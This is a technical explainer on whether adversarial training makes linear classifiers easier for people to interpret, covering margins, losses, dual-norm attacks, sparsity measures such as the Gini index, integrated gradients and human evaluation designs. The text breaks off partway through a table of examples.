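# Are adversarially robust linear classifiers easier for people to interpret than standard ones?

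## What is a robust linear classifier, and what is there to read in it?

A linear classifier sorts examples into two classes. It multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a weight, adds up the products and checks whether the total is above or below zero. The weights contain everything the classifier has learned from its training examples, which is why linear models have a reputation for being easy to understand. Lipton (2016) recounts in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gave interpretability as its reason for using logistic regression, a common linear classifier, for its credit models.

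Linear classifiers are also easy to fool. Someone who knows the weights can often reverse a decision by changing the inputs very slightly. Adversarial training is a way of choosing weights that withstand such changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the weights of a small neural network for handwritten digits became "significantly more localized and interpretable" after adversarial training. Their evidence was a pair of pictures, and the network was not linear. We need separate evidence to tell whether a linear classifier gains in the same way, and whether anyone besides its makers would find it easier to understand.

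### Score, margin and loss

Let x be the list of inputs, w the weight vector (the list of weights) and b a constant. The score, w·x + b, is the sum of each input times its weight, plus b. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), gives the example of an image with four pixels, whose brightness values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the constant is 1.1. The products are 11.2, −115.5, 2.4 and 4.0, so the cat score is −96.8. The lecture's example has a score for each of several classes, but when there are only two classes, the sign of a single score determines the class.

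Label the two classes +1 and −1, and call the label y. The margin of an example is its score times its label, y(w·x + b). A positive margin means a correct decision, and a large one means that the score is far from changing sign. (Some authors keep the word for a distance instead: in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) the margin is the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest training example.)

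Training needs a loss, a penalty that falls as the margin grows. Counting mistakes doesn't work because small changes to the weights leave the count the same, so it can't be used to tell which way to adjust them. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, an illustrated web article on linear classifiers, describes the two usual alternatives. The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is max(1 − z, 0), where z is the margin. It is 2 at a margin of −1, 0.7 at a margin of 0.3, and zero at any margin above 1. The logistic loss, used in logistic regression, is ln(1 + e^−z), which is always above zero. It is about 1.31 at a margin of −1 and about 0.13 at a margin of 2.

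Doubling w and b doubles every score without changing any decision, yet it lowers both losses on examples that were already classified correctly. Regularisation counters this by adding a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss. Ridge regularisation penalises the sum of their squares, and the lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values, which drives many weights to exactly zero. A multiplier, λ, sets the strength of the penalty.

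### Weights as a list and as a picture

When the inputs have names, people read the weights as a ranked list. An online statistics course, in *Chapter 5 Classification*, fits a logistic regression to data on 462 South African men, 160 of them heart-attack cases. In order of absolute size, the weights are:

| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| Family history of heart disease | 0.939 |
| LDL cholesterol | 0.185 |
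| Tobacco | 0.080 |
| Age | 0.043 |
| Obesity | −0.035 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.006 |
| Alcohol | 0.001 |

Each weight is the change in the score when its feature increases by one unit. Tobacco is measured in kilograms smoked over a lifetime, so one more kilogram multiplies the odds of heart disease by e^0.080, an increase of 8.3%. The order of the list is less meaningful because it depends on the units. Family history is either 0 or 1, but age is measured in years, and twenty extra years add 0.86 to the score, nearly as much as a family history does.

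*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) states that the size and sign of a linear model's weights "directly indicate contribution". That holds only if the inputs are on comparable scales. In the four-pixel image, the largest weight, 2.0, falls on a nearly black pixel and contributes 4 to the score, while the weight of −0.5 falls on a bright pixel and contributes −115.5. So there are two quantities to read: the weights, which describe the classifier as a whole, and each weight times its input, which accounts for one decision. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls the first global and the second local.

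Spam filters give the same kind of list, with words in place of medical measurements. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999) describes each of 4,601 emails with 57 numbers, mostly the frequencies of particular words. Its documentation warns that the word "george" (the first name of one of the dataset's creators) and the area code 650 are signs of legitimate mail in this collection, because that mail came from filed work and personal correspondence.

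Images have too many inputs to list, and the inputs have no names, so people arrange the weights in the positions of their pixels and view them as a picture. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels, so a classifier that separates 3s from 7s has 784 weights, which form a picture of the same size. Johnson (2019), in a university lecture on linear classifiers, calls such a picture a template. Johnson's example template for "horse" has two heads, because a single template cannot capture several different arrangements of the same object.

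The weight picture of a linear classifier is also its saliency map, the gradient of the score with respect to the input. Adding one unit to a pixel changes the score by exactly that pixel's weight, whatever the rest of the image contains. A deep network's saliency map depends on the image, and Lipton cautions that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

### Attacks and their budgets

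An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a classifier's inputs, chosen to worsen its decision as much as possible. A norm measures the size of the change, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed. Three norms matter here. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the inputs, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single input. If an attacker changes three inputs by −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, the change has an ℓ1 norm of 1.5, an ℓ2 norm of about 0.87 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.5.

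The choice of norm decides what the attacker will do. Take the weights (3, −2, 1), no constant, and the input (1, 1, 1), whose true label is +1. The score is 2, which is correct. Now give the attacker a budget of 0.5 in each norm in turn:

| Norm | Most damaging change | New score |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (−0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | about (−0.40, 0.27, −0.13) | about 0.13 |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | −1 |

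Under ℓ1, the attacker's best choice is to put the whole change into the input with the largest weight. Under ℓ2, the best change to each input is proportional to its weight. Under ℓ∞, each input has its own limit, so the attacker moves every input by the full 0.5 in its harmful direction. Only the ℓ∞ attack reverses the decision. The strength of an attack therefore depends on the norm as well as on ε.

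With three inputs, a change of 0.5 is easy to notice. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why much smaller changes are enough to change the classification when there are many inputs. If an input has n numbers and the average absolute weight is m, an ℓ∞ attacker can shift the score by ε × m × n. This shift grows with n even though no single number changes by more than ε. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* argues instead that the root cause of vulnerability is a boundary that lies close to the data, regardless of the number of inputs.

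Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to separate MNIST 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of unaltered images. When they allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.25, on a scale from 0 (blank) to 1 (full ink), the error rate rose to 99%. People can still read digits altered this much, because each pixel in effect records only ink or no ink. The classifier had a standard accuracy of 98.4% (the share of unaltered examples it gets right) and a robust accuracy of 1% (the share it still gets right after the worst allowed change).

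### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training chooses the weights that make the average loss on the n unaltered training examples as small as possible. With f for the loss, it solves

minimise over w and b: (1/n) Σ f( yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) )

Adversarial training lets the attacker move first. It chooses the weights that minimise the average loss after each example has undergone its worst allowed change δ:

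minimise over w and b: (1/n) Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of f( yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δ) + b) )

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation for deep networks because of the inner maximum, and in practice the worst change can only be approximated. For a linear classifier, the maximum can be computed exactly, as in the table of attacks above, because the largest possible drop in the margin is ε times a particular norm of w, the dual norm. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) points out that the outer problem is convex for linear regression, which predicts a quantity instead of a class, so training cannot get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the global one. The outer problem is also convex for linear classification with the hinge or logistic loss.

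A robust linear classifier is one that keeps a high robust accuracy for a stated norm and ε. The word "robust" has no definite meaning without both, and a classifier that resists ℓ1 attacks may fail against ℓ∞ ones. A robust classifier has the same number of weights as a standard one, and it multiplies them by the inputs and adds up the products in the same way, so any gain in readability has to come from the values of the weights.

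### Why a linear classifier can be hard to read

The most obvious obstacle to reading a linear model is the number of weights. The course that fits the heart-disease model also has a leukaemia example with 72 patients and the activity of 3,571 genes as inputs. Nobody can take in 3,571 weights at a glance, and if most are small but not zero, there is no obvious place to stop reading. Lipton concludes that linear models are not intrinsically interpretable, and that one with enough inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

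When a classifier has too many weights to read one by one, they can be shown as an image, but the image may look like noise. Goodfellow and colleagues printed the signs of the weights from their classifier of 3s and 7s as an image. They wrote that a person would not readily connect it with the difference between the two digits, even though the classifier was more than 98% accurate. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* also describes weights on MNIST that become hard to interpret when regularisation is weak and the classifier fits a few awkward training examples.

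A linear classifier's weights can mislead even when it has only a few named inputs. In the heart-disease data, obesity on its own predicts heart disease, but its weight in the table is negative because it is correlated with the other inputs. A reader could wrongly conclude that obesity protects the heart. Lipton similarly warns that, when predicting flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

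### Three things "interpretable" may mean

These obstacles frustrate different readers, because people want different things from a list of weights. Some want to predict the classifier's output. Lipton calls this simulatability, which requires that a person with the input and the weights be able to work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Experiments can test this. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes an earlier study that measured how far people's estimates fell from a linear model's actual output. In the paper's own study, people answered multiple-choice questions about the output of formulas. A person can work out the four-pixel classifier's output with pencil and paper, but can't reasonably do so for a classifier with 784 weights, even if those weights form a clear picture.

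A person may instead want to recognise the pattern that raises the score. Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, formalise this idea by defining a model as completely human-interpretable if each step of its processing closely matches a step in how a person recognises the same thing, such as seeing a 4 as an angled stroke crossed by an upright one. They concede that nobody can write down all the ways people recognise a 4, so in practice they show a user how a feature responds to sample images and ask whether the feature corresponds to anything meaningful. A linear classifier has no intermediate steps to check, so for images the test is whether someone looking at the weight picture can tell what it shows.

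The remaining aim is to learn something true about the data, using the classifier as a means. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows on linear models that this aim can conflict with explaining the model itself. The paper compares two ways of dividing the credit for a prediction among the inputs. One credits only inputs that the model uses, and the other also credits inputs correlated with those. For applicants whom a bank's model had turned down, the first method was a much better guide to which changes would lower their predicted risk of default. The second method was better at identifying which 40 of 1,000 genes determined a drug response, in a test that used real gene measurements, a simulated response and a lasso model trained to predict it. Sharing the credit recovered more of the 40 genes because the lasso tends to pick a few inputs from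 a correlated group and ignore the rest.

A short list of weights may help someone predict the output but hinder someone looking for the relevant genes. Lipton asks that any claim about interpretability specify a definition, and the spam data show why this matters. A filter that relies heavily on "george" is easy to predict, and the word is easy to recognise, but a reader would be wrong to assume the pattern holds for spam in general.

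## How can the interpretability of a linear classifier be measured?

Predicting a classifier's output, recognising the pattern in its weights and learning about the data are different aims, so each needs its own measure. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of interpretability by how much they involve people. In the most demanding tests, experts do a real task, such as diagnosis, and researchers check whether the explanation improves their work. In less demanding tests, lay people do a simplified task. The least demanding tests involve no people and use a proxy for interpretability, such as sparsity, computed from the model.

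Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxy measures of interpretability most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, but researchers often have practical reasons to use them sooner. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* scores linear models by their number of non-zero weights, on the grounds that people disagree about what is comprehensible and their judgements are almost impossible to standardise across different kinds of model.

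### Sparsity

The number of non-zero weights, written ‖w‖₀, is the number of multiplications a person must do to reproduce the classifier's score. But a weight of 0.000001 counts as much as a weight of 5, and Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, consider this measure completely inappropriate when there is noise. One remedy is to count only weights above a threshold, but then the count depends on the threshold chosen.

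Two other measures take the sizes of the weights into account. The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. Sort the N absolute weights from smallest to largest and call the k-th of them aₖ. Then

G(w) = 1 − 2 Σₖ (aₖ / ‖w‖₁) × (N − k + ½) / N

The index is 0 when all the weights have the same absolute value. Its maximum, as *Low Rank Optimization for Efficient Deep Learning* (2023) notes, is 1 − 1/N, which it reaches when only one weight differs from zero. The other measure is due to Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*:

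H(w) = (√N − ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂) / (√N − 1)

It runs from 0 for equal absolute weights to exactly 1 for a single non-zero weight.

Take two invented weight vectors, a sparse one, (0, −1, 9, 0), and an even one, (3, −2, 2, −3). The absolute weights add up to 10 in both, so each weight's share of the total is its absolute value divided by 10. The Gini index multiplies each share by a factor that falls as the weights get larger:

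| Rank k | Factor | Sparse: share | Product | Even: share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1750 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1250 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.1 | 0.0375 | 0.3 | 0.1125 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.1125 | 0.3 | 0.0375 |
| Sum | | | 0.15 | | 0.45 |

The Gini index is 1 minus twice each sum, which gives 0.70 for the sparse vector and 0.10 for the even one. The maximum for four weights is 0.75. Hoyer's measure gives 0.90 and 0.04 for the same two vectors. Changing the two zeros in the sparse vector to 0.01 raises the count of non-zero weights from 2 to 4, but the Gini index is still 0.70 to two decimal places.

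Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen sparsity measures against six requirements, and only the Gini index met them all. One requirement is that multiplying every weight by the same number must not change the score. This matters for classifiers because doubling w and b changes no decision. Hoyer's measure also meets this requirement, and *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses it for that reason, though it notes that the measure arguably captures skewness instead of sparsity. Another requirement is that joining the vector to a copy of itself must not change the score. Hoyer's measure fails this one, dropping from 0.90 to 0.69 for the sparse vector, while the Gini index stays at 0.70. This matters for images because doubling a picture's resolution roughly replaces each weight with four copies.

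These requirements come from economics and signal processing, and they don't all suit a reader. A vector written out twice takes twice as long to work through. Hurley and Rickard also require that adding zeros raise the score. If the even vector gains four inputs that the classifier never uses, its Gini index rises from 0.10 to 0.55, although the reader still has the same four weights to consider. The count is crude, but it is a better guide for someone who wants to predict the output.

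Units cause more trouble, because changing them can change a sparsity score without changing any decision. If the first input of the even vector is a distance, converting it from metres to kilometres raises its weight from 3 to 3,000 and the Gini index from 0.10 to 0.75. Sparsity scores are therefore comparable only between classifiers that use the same inputs on the same scales. The scales also affect the weights that training produces. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (2025) found that the lasso and ridge weights of yes-or-no inputs, such as family history in the heart-disease data, depend markedly on how common "yes" is. The strength of this effect depends on the rescaling method. Dividing such an input by its standard deviation (for ridge) or its variance (for the lasso) reduces the problem but makes the estimates more variable.

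None of these scores measures whether a person would recognise a picture of the weights, because none depends on the order of the weights. Shuffling the pixels of a picture that plainly shows a 3 produces noise with the same count, Gini index and Hoyer score. When Hoyer broke photographs of faces down into components, raising the required sparseness from 0.5 to 0.75 changed the components from whole faces to local features. Both may be recognisable, and the score doesn't show which is easier to recognise. The nearest thing to a computed measure of recognition is an alignment score, which compares a saliency map with the image itself.

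### Attributions for a single decision

A reader may care less about the whole weight vector than about why the classifier rejected one applicant. An attribution divides the credit for one output among the input features. Integrated gradients, a widely used attribution method, compares the input x with a baseline u, such as a blank image. It averages the gradient of the output F along the straight line from u to x, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature, xᵢ − uᵢ.

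For most networks a computer has to approximate that average. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, give an exact formula for one-layer models, where the output is some smooth function A of the weighted sum, F(x) = A(w·x). The gradient for input i at any point on the line is wᵢ times the slope of A at that point. The slope is the same for all inputs, so its average along the line is a single number that they share. Each attribution is therefore wᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ) times that number. The attributions must add up to F(x) − F(u), which fixes the number and gives

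IGᵢ = [F(x) − F(u)] × wᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ) / (w·(x − u))

With the weights (3, −2, 1) and the input (1, 1, 1) from the earlier example of attacks, and a baseline of zeros, the attributions are 3, −2 and 1 if F is the score itself. They add up to the score of 2. If F is instead the probability that logistic regression derives from the score, it rises from 0.50 at the baseline to 0.88 at the input, and the attributions are about 0.57, −0.38 and 0.19, in the same proportions.

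By this formula, sparse weights imply sparse attributions, because an input with zero weight gets zero credit whatever its value. The converse doesn't hold, since an input that equals its baseline also gets no credit. Small weights don't guarantee small attributions, because a large input can make up for a small weight, as in the four-pixel cat image.

Chalasani and colleagues measure conciseness by computing the Gini index of the absolute attributions for each test example and averaging the results. This avoids the problem with units, because converting metres to kilometres multiplies the weight by 1,000 and divides the input by 1,000, leaving the attribution unchanged. However, the attributions depend on the choice of baseline. In the heart-disease model, age contributes 2.58 to the score of a 60-year-old if the baseline is age 0, but 0.43 if the baseline is age 50.

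The attributions can also be sparse because the data are sparse. In their mushroom dataset, 22 categorical features become about 120 yes-or-no inputs, only 22 of which are "yes" for any one mushroom. Even if those 22 inputs had equal attributions, measured against a baseline of zeros, the Gini index would be about 0.82. Chalasani and colleagues therefore report how much the index improves on that of a standard model trained on the same data.

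### Stability

Someone who reads the weights to learn about the data needs to know whether another sample would have produced similar weights. They can check this directly by retraining the classifier on random subsets of the data and comparing the weights. Sparsity can make the weights less stable. Because the lasso keeps only a few inputs from a correlated group, it may keep different ones when the sample changes slightly. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) proves that the lasso is not stable in the formal sense that leaving out one training example has little effect on the loss.

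Sparse estimates can depend on arbitrary choices by the analyst, even when the data stay the same. Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, reran three economic studies that had used lasso-type methods to choose among hundreds or thousands of control variables. One examined whether wartime deaths among semi-skilled white soldiers had opened semi-skilled jobs to Black workers in the American South. Some of its control variables were redundant, so the analyst had to make an arbitrary choice about which to drop. Depending on that choice, the estimated effect ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. Ordinary least squares, which has no penalty on the weights, gives the same estimate whichever redundant variables are dropped. These are regressions with one effect of interest, not classifiers, but anyone who reads a sparse list of weights as a finding about the world has the same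 problem.

Stability can also mean that similar inputs get similar explanations. Chalasani and colleagues measure this by the largest total change in the attributions when the input moves within a small neighbourhood. For the score of a linear classifier, changing input i by δᵢ changes its attribution by wᵢδᵢ, so if no input may move by more than ε, the total change is at most ε‖w‖₁. An ℓ∞ attacker can reduce the margin by at most the same amount. Chalasani and colleagues prove a similar result for the loss. With the hinge or logistic loss, standard training plus a penalty on unstable attributions is exactly ℓ∞ adversarial training. Stable attributions are therefore not independent evidence that adversarial training makes a linear classifier more interpretable, because the training minimises the instability being measured.

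The saliency map of a linear classifier's score is its weight picture, so it is perfectly stable across inputs. If the output is a probability, the map keeps its pattern but its overall strength varies with the input. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, show that the change in strength is at most a constant times ‖w‖₂² times the distance between the two inputs. Halving w and b cuts this limit to a quarter without changing any decision, so a low limit is weak evidence of readability.

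Measures of stability may disagree for deep networks. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, made the saliency maps for an image with and without added noise more alike. But another measure, which compares the change in the map with the change in the network's output, worsened from 11.0 to 13.1 (lower is better).

### Obscure inputs and tidy pictures

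A sparse and stable classifier can still be hard to interpret if its inputs have no clear meaning to the reader. For example, three weights on inputs called "component 4", "component 17" and "component 31" are easy to calculate with but explain very little. Lipton calls the missing property decomposability, which means that each input, weight and step of the calculation has an intuitive explanation. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) likewise says that the interpretability of a linear model depends on how meaningful its inputs are as well as on its size.

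Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, argue that a scientific equation discovered by machine learning is not interpretable just because it is sparse. All sixteen papers in their summary table treat sparsity as at least part of interpretability, and only two also require a physical mechanism. Rowan and Doostan imagine a short formula, u = λ₁F − λ₂F², that fits measurements of a bending beam. An engineer can identify the first term as ordinary elasticity and the second as stiffening. If F instead stands for hours of study and u for an exam result, the formula is just as sparse, but it is no longer clear what either term represents. They argue that prior knowledge of the subject makes the formula readable.

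There is some evidence that sparsity helps interpretability but doesn't guarantee it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights in transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots. A weight counted as interpretable only if a description of it held up on data that wasn't used to find the description. In two sparse models, about 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights passed, against about 1% in a comparable dense model.

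An image of a classifier's weights can mislead by hiding small weights that add up to a large total. Suppose ten of 784 weights equal 1 and the other 774 equal 0.02. The image looks like ten bright dots on an empty background, and counting the weights above 0.05 also gives ten. But the faint weights add up to 15.48 and the bright ones to 10, so an ℓ∞ attacker gets about 61% of the possible effect from pixels that appear blank. The Gini index, at 0.38, is some sign of this. It would be safer to state beside the image what share of the total absolute weight is visible.

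### Tests with people

The most direct way to test whether people can predict a classifier is a simulation task, and Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two versions. In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and say what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change to produce a different one. Linear classifiers suit counterfactual simulation well because the answers are easy to check. For example, if the weights are (3, −2, 1) and the score is 2, lowering the first input by more than two-thirds makes the score negative and reverses the decision.

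When a classifier is accurate, people can do well on a simulation task without understanding its weights. A participant who ignored the weights of Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier of 3s and 7s and just read the digit would correctly predict its output on more than 98% of unaltered images. The same strategy would nearly always fail on images altered to fool the classifier. It would work much better on such images for a robust classifier, which is designed to agree with people more often on them. People could therefore predict a robust classifier more accurately even if its weights were no easier to read. A fair comparison needs a control group that sees no weights, and enough cases in which the classifier is wrong. Even then, success shows only that people can predict the model, not that they have learned anything true about the data.

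Error detection comes closer to that last aim. The experimenter gives participants a classifier with a known flaw and records whether they find it. Doshi-Velez and Kim list identifying errors among the outcomes worth measuring in real applications, and suggest comparing the explanation with one written by a person. The result depends heavily on what participants already know. For example, they can't tell whether a spam filter's weight on "george" is a mistake unless they know whose mail the filter was trained on. Participants may therefore miss a flaw because they lack background knowledge, even if the classifier is easy to interpret.

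To test recognition, an experimenter can show people a picture of the weights and ask what it depicts, or show them two pictures and ask which is better. The second method, called forced choice, is quick and easy to score, but it only ranks the pictures. Nine people in ten may prefer one picture even if none of them could have identified either picture alone. Someone who recognises a 3 in the weights may still be unable to predict how the classifier will treat a badly written 3.

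Ratings are the easiest measure to collect but the hardest to interpret. Bhusal and colleagues showed 60 saliency maps to each of 65 graduate students with experience of computer vision. The maps came from deep networks trained in three ways. The students rated on a five-point scale whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision, and whether it led them to trust the classification. They also chose the most comprehensible of three maps shown side by side. They never had to predict what a network would do or find a mistake in it, so a high rating shows that a map satisfied them but not that they understood the network. Lipton warns that developers who optimise explanations to please people may produce plausible but misleading ones. He compares this to college admissions, where journalists and social scientists have found that praise for an applicant's "leadership" can disguise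 discrimination.

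## What does adversarial training do to the weights?

The worst attack on a linear classifier has an exact formula, so we can write its effect into the loss. Adversarial training then becomes ordinary training with one extra term, the attack budget times a norm of the weights.

### The worst attack in closed form

Take an example x with label y. When the attacker adds a change δ, the margin becomes

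y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y w·δ

The first part is the original margin, which the attacker can't affect. The second part depends on the label but not on x, so the attacker solves the same problem of making y w·δ as negative as the budget allows for every example in a class.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each input can move by up to ε regardless of the others. Changing input i by δᵢ adds y wᵢδᵢ to the margin, and this is lowest when δᵢ has size ε and the opposite sign to y wᵢ. The worst change is therefore δ = −yε sign(w), where sign(w) replaces each weight with +1 or −1. This change reduces the margin by ε|wᵢ| for each input i, which adds up to ε‖w‖₁.

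The most damaging ℓ2 change points in the direction of −y w and reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₂. The ℓ1 attacker, as in the earlier example, applies the whole budget ε to the input with the largest absolute weight, which reduces the margin by ε‖w‖∞.

| Attack | Worst change | Drop in margin |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | −yε sign(w) | ε‖w‖₁ |
| ℓ2 | −yε w/‖w‖₂ | ε‖w‖₂ |
| ℓ1 | ε on the input with the largest absolute weight, in the harmful direction | ε‖w‖∞ |

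The norms in the last column are dual to the norms used to measure the attacks. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) traces the general rule to Hölder's inequality, under which w·δ can never exceed the norm of δ times the dual norm of w. For any w there is a δ that reaches this limit, so the formula is exact. In the earlier example, with weights (3, −2, 1) and a budget of 0.5, the dual norms are 6, 3.74 and 3, and the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks lowered the score by half of these amounts, respectively.

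Since the loss never rises as the margin grows, the lowest margin gives the highest loss. Writing ‖w‖* for the dual norm, adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

f( y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖* )

With the logistic loss and an ℓ∞ attack, adversarial training minimizes the average of ln(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))). Goodfellow and colleagues derived this case, but their printed formula also multiplies the norm by the label, so the attack would help the classifier on every example labelled −1. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) points out the error and gives the correct formula.

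Doubling w and b doubles both the margin and the drop an attack can cause, so a classifier can't become robust just by scaling its weights. An example stays correctly classified under attack only if its margin divided by ‖w‖* is more than ε. That ratio is the example's distance to the boundary, measured in the attacker's norm. To increase that distance, training has to change the proportions of the weights.

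### An example with 101 inputs

Suppose a classifier has one strong input and a hundred weak ones, and no constant. Count each input as positive when it points to the correct class. The strong input averages 1 and has a weight of 1, so it contributes 1 to the average margin. Each weak input averages 0.2 and has a weight of 0.1, so it contributes 0.02, and the hundred together contribute 2. Now let an ℓ∞ attacker move every input by up to 0.3:

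| | Strong input | Hundred weak inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin before the attack | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Drop | 0.3 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Average margin after the attack | 0.7 | −1 | −0.3 |

The weak inputs supply two-thirds of the margin without the attack, but they reduce the margin under attack. Each one averages 0.2 and the attacker can move it by 0.3, which makes its average contribution negative. The strong input alone would keep a margin of 0.7. Giving a weak input a smaller weight reduces the harm but can't make the input helpful, because its contribution and the damage shrink in proportion. At this budget, the weak inputs are non-robust features, meaning that they predict the label on unaltered data but the attacker can reverse them. At a budget of 0.1 they would be worth keeping, since the full classifier would have an average margin of 1.9 after the attack, compared with 0.9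 for the strong input alone.

An ℓ2 attack of size 0.3 is much weaker. The Euclidean length of the weight vector is √(1 + 100 × 0.01), or about 1.41, so the margin drops by only 0.42, to 2.58. The attacker has to spread a change of fixed Euclidean length over all the inputs, so each weak input moves by only about 0.02. An ℓ1 attack of the same size lowers the margin by 0.3, to 2.7. Dropping the weak inputs would leave a margin of 0.7 under either attack, so the classifier should keep them in these cases.

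The same data and the same ε therefore favour different weights depending on the norm. However, the example uses averages and weights chosen by hand, and it doesn't show which weights reach exactly zero in training. The next section covers that question.

### A penalty inside the loss

ℓ∞ adversarial training resembles lasso regularisation because both penalise ‖w‖₁. The lasso adds λ‖w‖₁ to the average loss, whereas adversarial training subtracts the norm from the margin before computing the loss.

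This affects how strongly training pulls the weights towards zero. If ‖w‖₁ grows by a small amount and the original margins stay the same, the lasso penalty grows by λ times that amount, however well the classifier is doing. The adversarial loss grows by ε times that amount, multiplied by the steepness of the loss at the attacked margin. For the logistic loss the steepness at a margin z is 1/(1 + e^z), which is close to 1 for badly misclassified examples and close to 0 for confidently classified ones. With ε = 0.25, the pull is as strong as that of an ordinary penalty with the following λ:

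| Margin after the attack | Steepness of the loss | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.0017 |

Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as an advantage of adversarial training, because the penalty can fade once the classifier is confident enough. Their evidence came from a neural network for handwritten digits. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a λ of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% training error. Smaller penalties allowed it to train but brought no benefit. Galloway and colleagues object that this was a single trial. It is also weak evidence about linear classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues also warned that the penalty won't fade if the model can't fit the attacked data.

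The logistic regression on 3s and 7s that misclassified 99% of attacked images had only standard training. Galloway and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier adversarially with ε = 0.25, and the penalty on the weights did not fade. Early in training, the classifier is poor and most examples lie where the loss is almost linear, so the norm acts like an ordinary ℓ1 penalty. The penalty shrinks the weights, which shrinks the margins and keeps the examples on the steep part of the loss. The final classifier correctly classified about 96% of unaltered images and 71% of attacked ones.

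In the same experiments, ordinary ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties with λ = 3.25 both kept accuracy on unaltered images at about 96%. Accuracy on attacked images was 57% with the ℓ1 penalty and 36% with the ℓ2 penalty. The ℓ1 penalty would be expected to do better against an ℓ∞ attack, because the ℓ1 norm is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm. Adversarial training did better than both. Raising the ℓ1 penalty to λ = 32 increased accuracy under attack to 75%, so on this task most of the protection is available without adversarial training.

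The protection was also specific to the norm used in training. Galloway and colleagues set a few pixels to full ink at the positions of the adversarially trained classifier's largest positive and negative weights. This made the classifier no better than guessing, whereas the standard classifier withstood the same treatment.

Galloway and colleagues also explain the ℓ2 case geometrically. If d is the distance from an example to the boundary, positive on the side of class +1, the score is ‖w‖₂ × d and the attacked margin is ‖w‖₂ × (yd − ε). Adversarial training thus shifts every example by ε towards the wrong side of the boundary. An ℓ2 penalty instead acts on ‖w‖₂, which sets how steeply the loss changes with distance. Galloway and colleagues conclude that penalties are safer because a large enough shift puts every example on the wrong side. When they raised ε to 0.5, training failed. This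 is to be expected for ℓ∞ attacks on images whose pixels run from 0 to 1, because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey.

### When the penalty is exactly ordinary regularisation

For support vector machines there is a version of the problem in which the norm comes out of the loss entirely. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that minimising the worst-case total hinge loss is the same as minimising

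c‖w‖* + Σ max(1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b), 0)

This is a regularised support vector machine with a penalty of strength c. The proof assumes the hinge loss, training examples that no linear classifier can separate perfectly, and an attacker with one budget, c, to share among all the examples.

Because the examples aren't separable, any choice of weights misclassifies at least one of them. The hinge loss of a misclassified example rises by 1 for each unit of lost margin, so an attacker who uses the whole budget on that example adds exactly c‖w‖* to the total loss. No other use of the budget can add more, because the hinge loss never rises faster than that.

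Adversarial training in its usual form gives every example its own budget, and then the equivalence breaks down. Here are four invented examples, for a classifier with ‖w‖* = 1:

| | Example A | Example B | Example C | Example D | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
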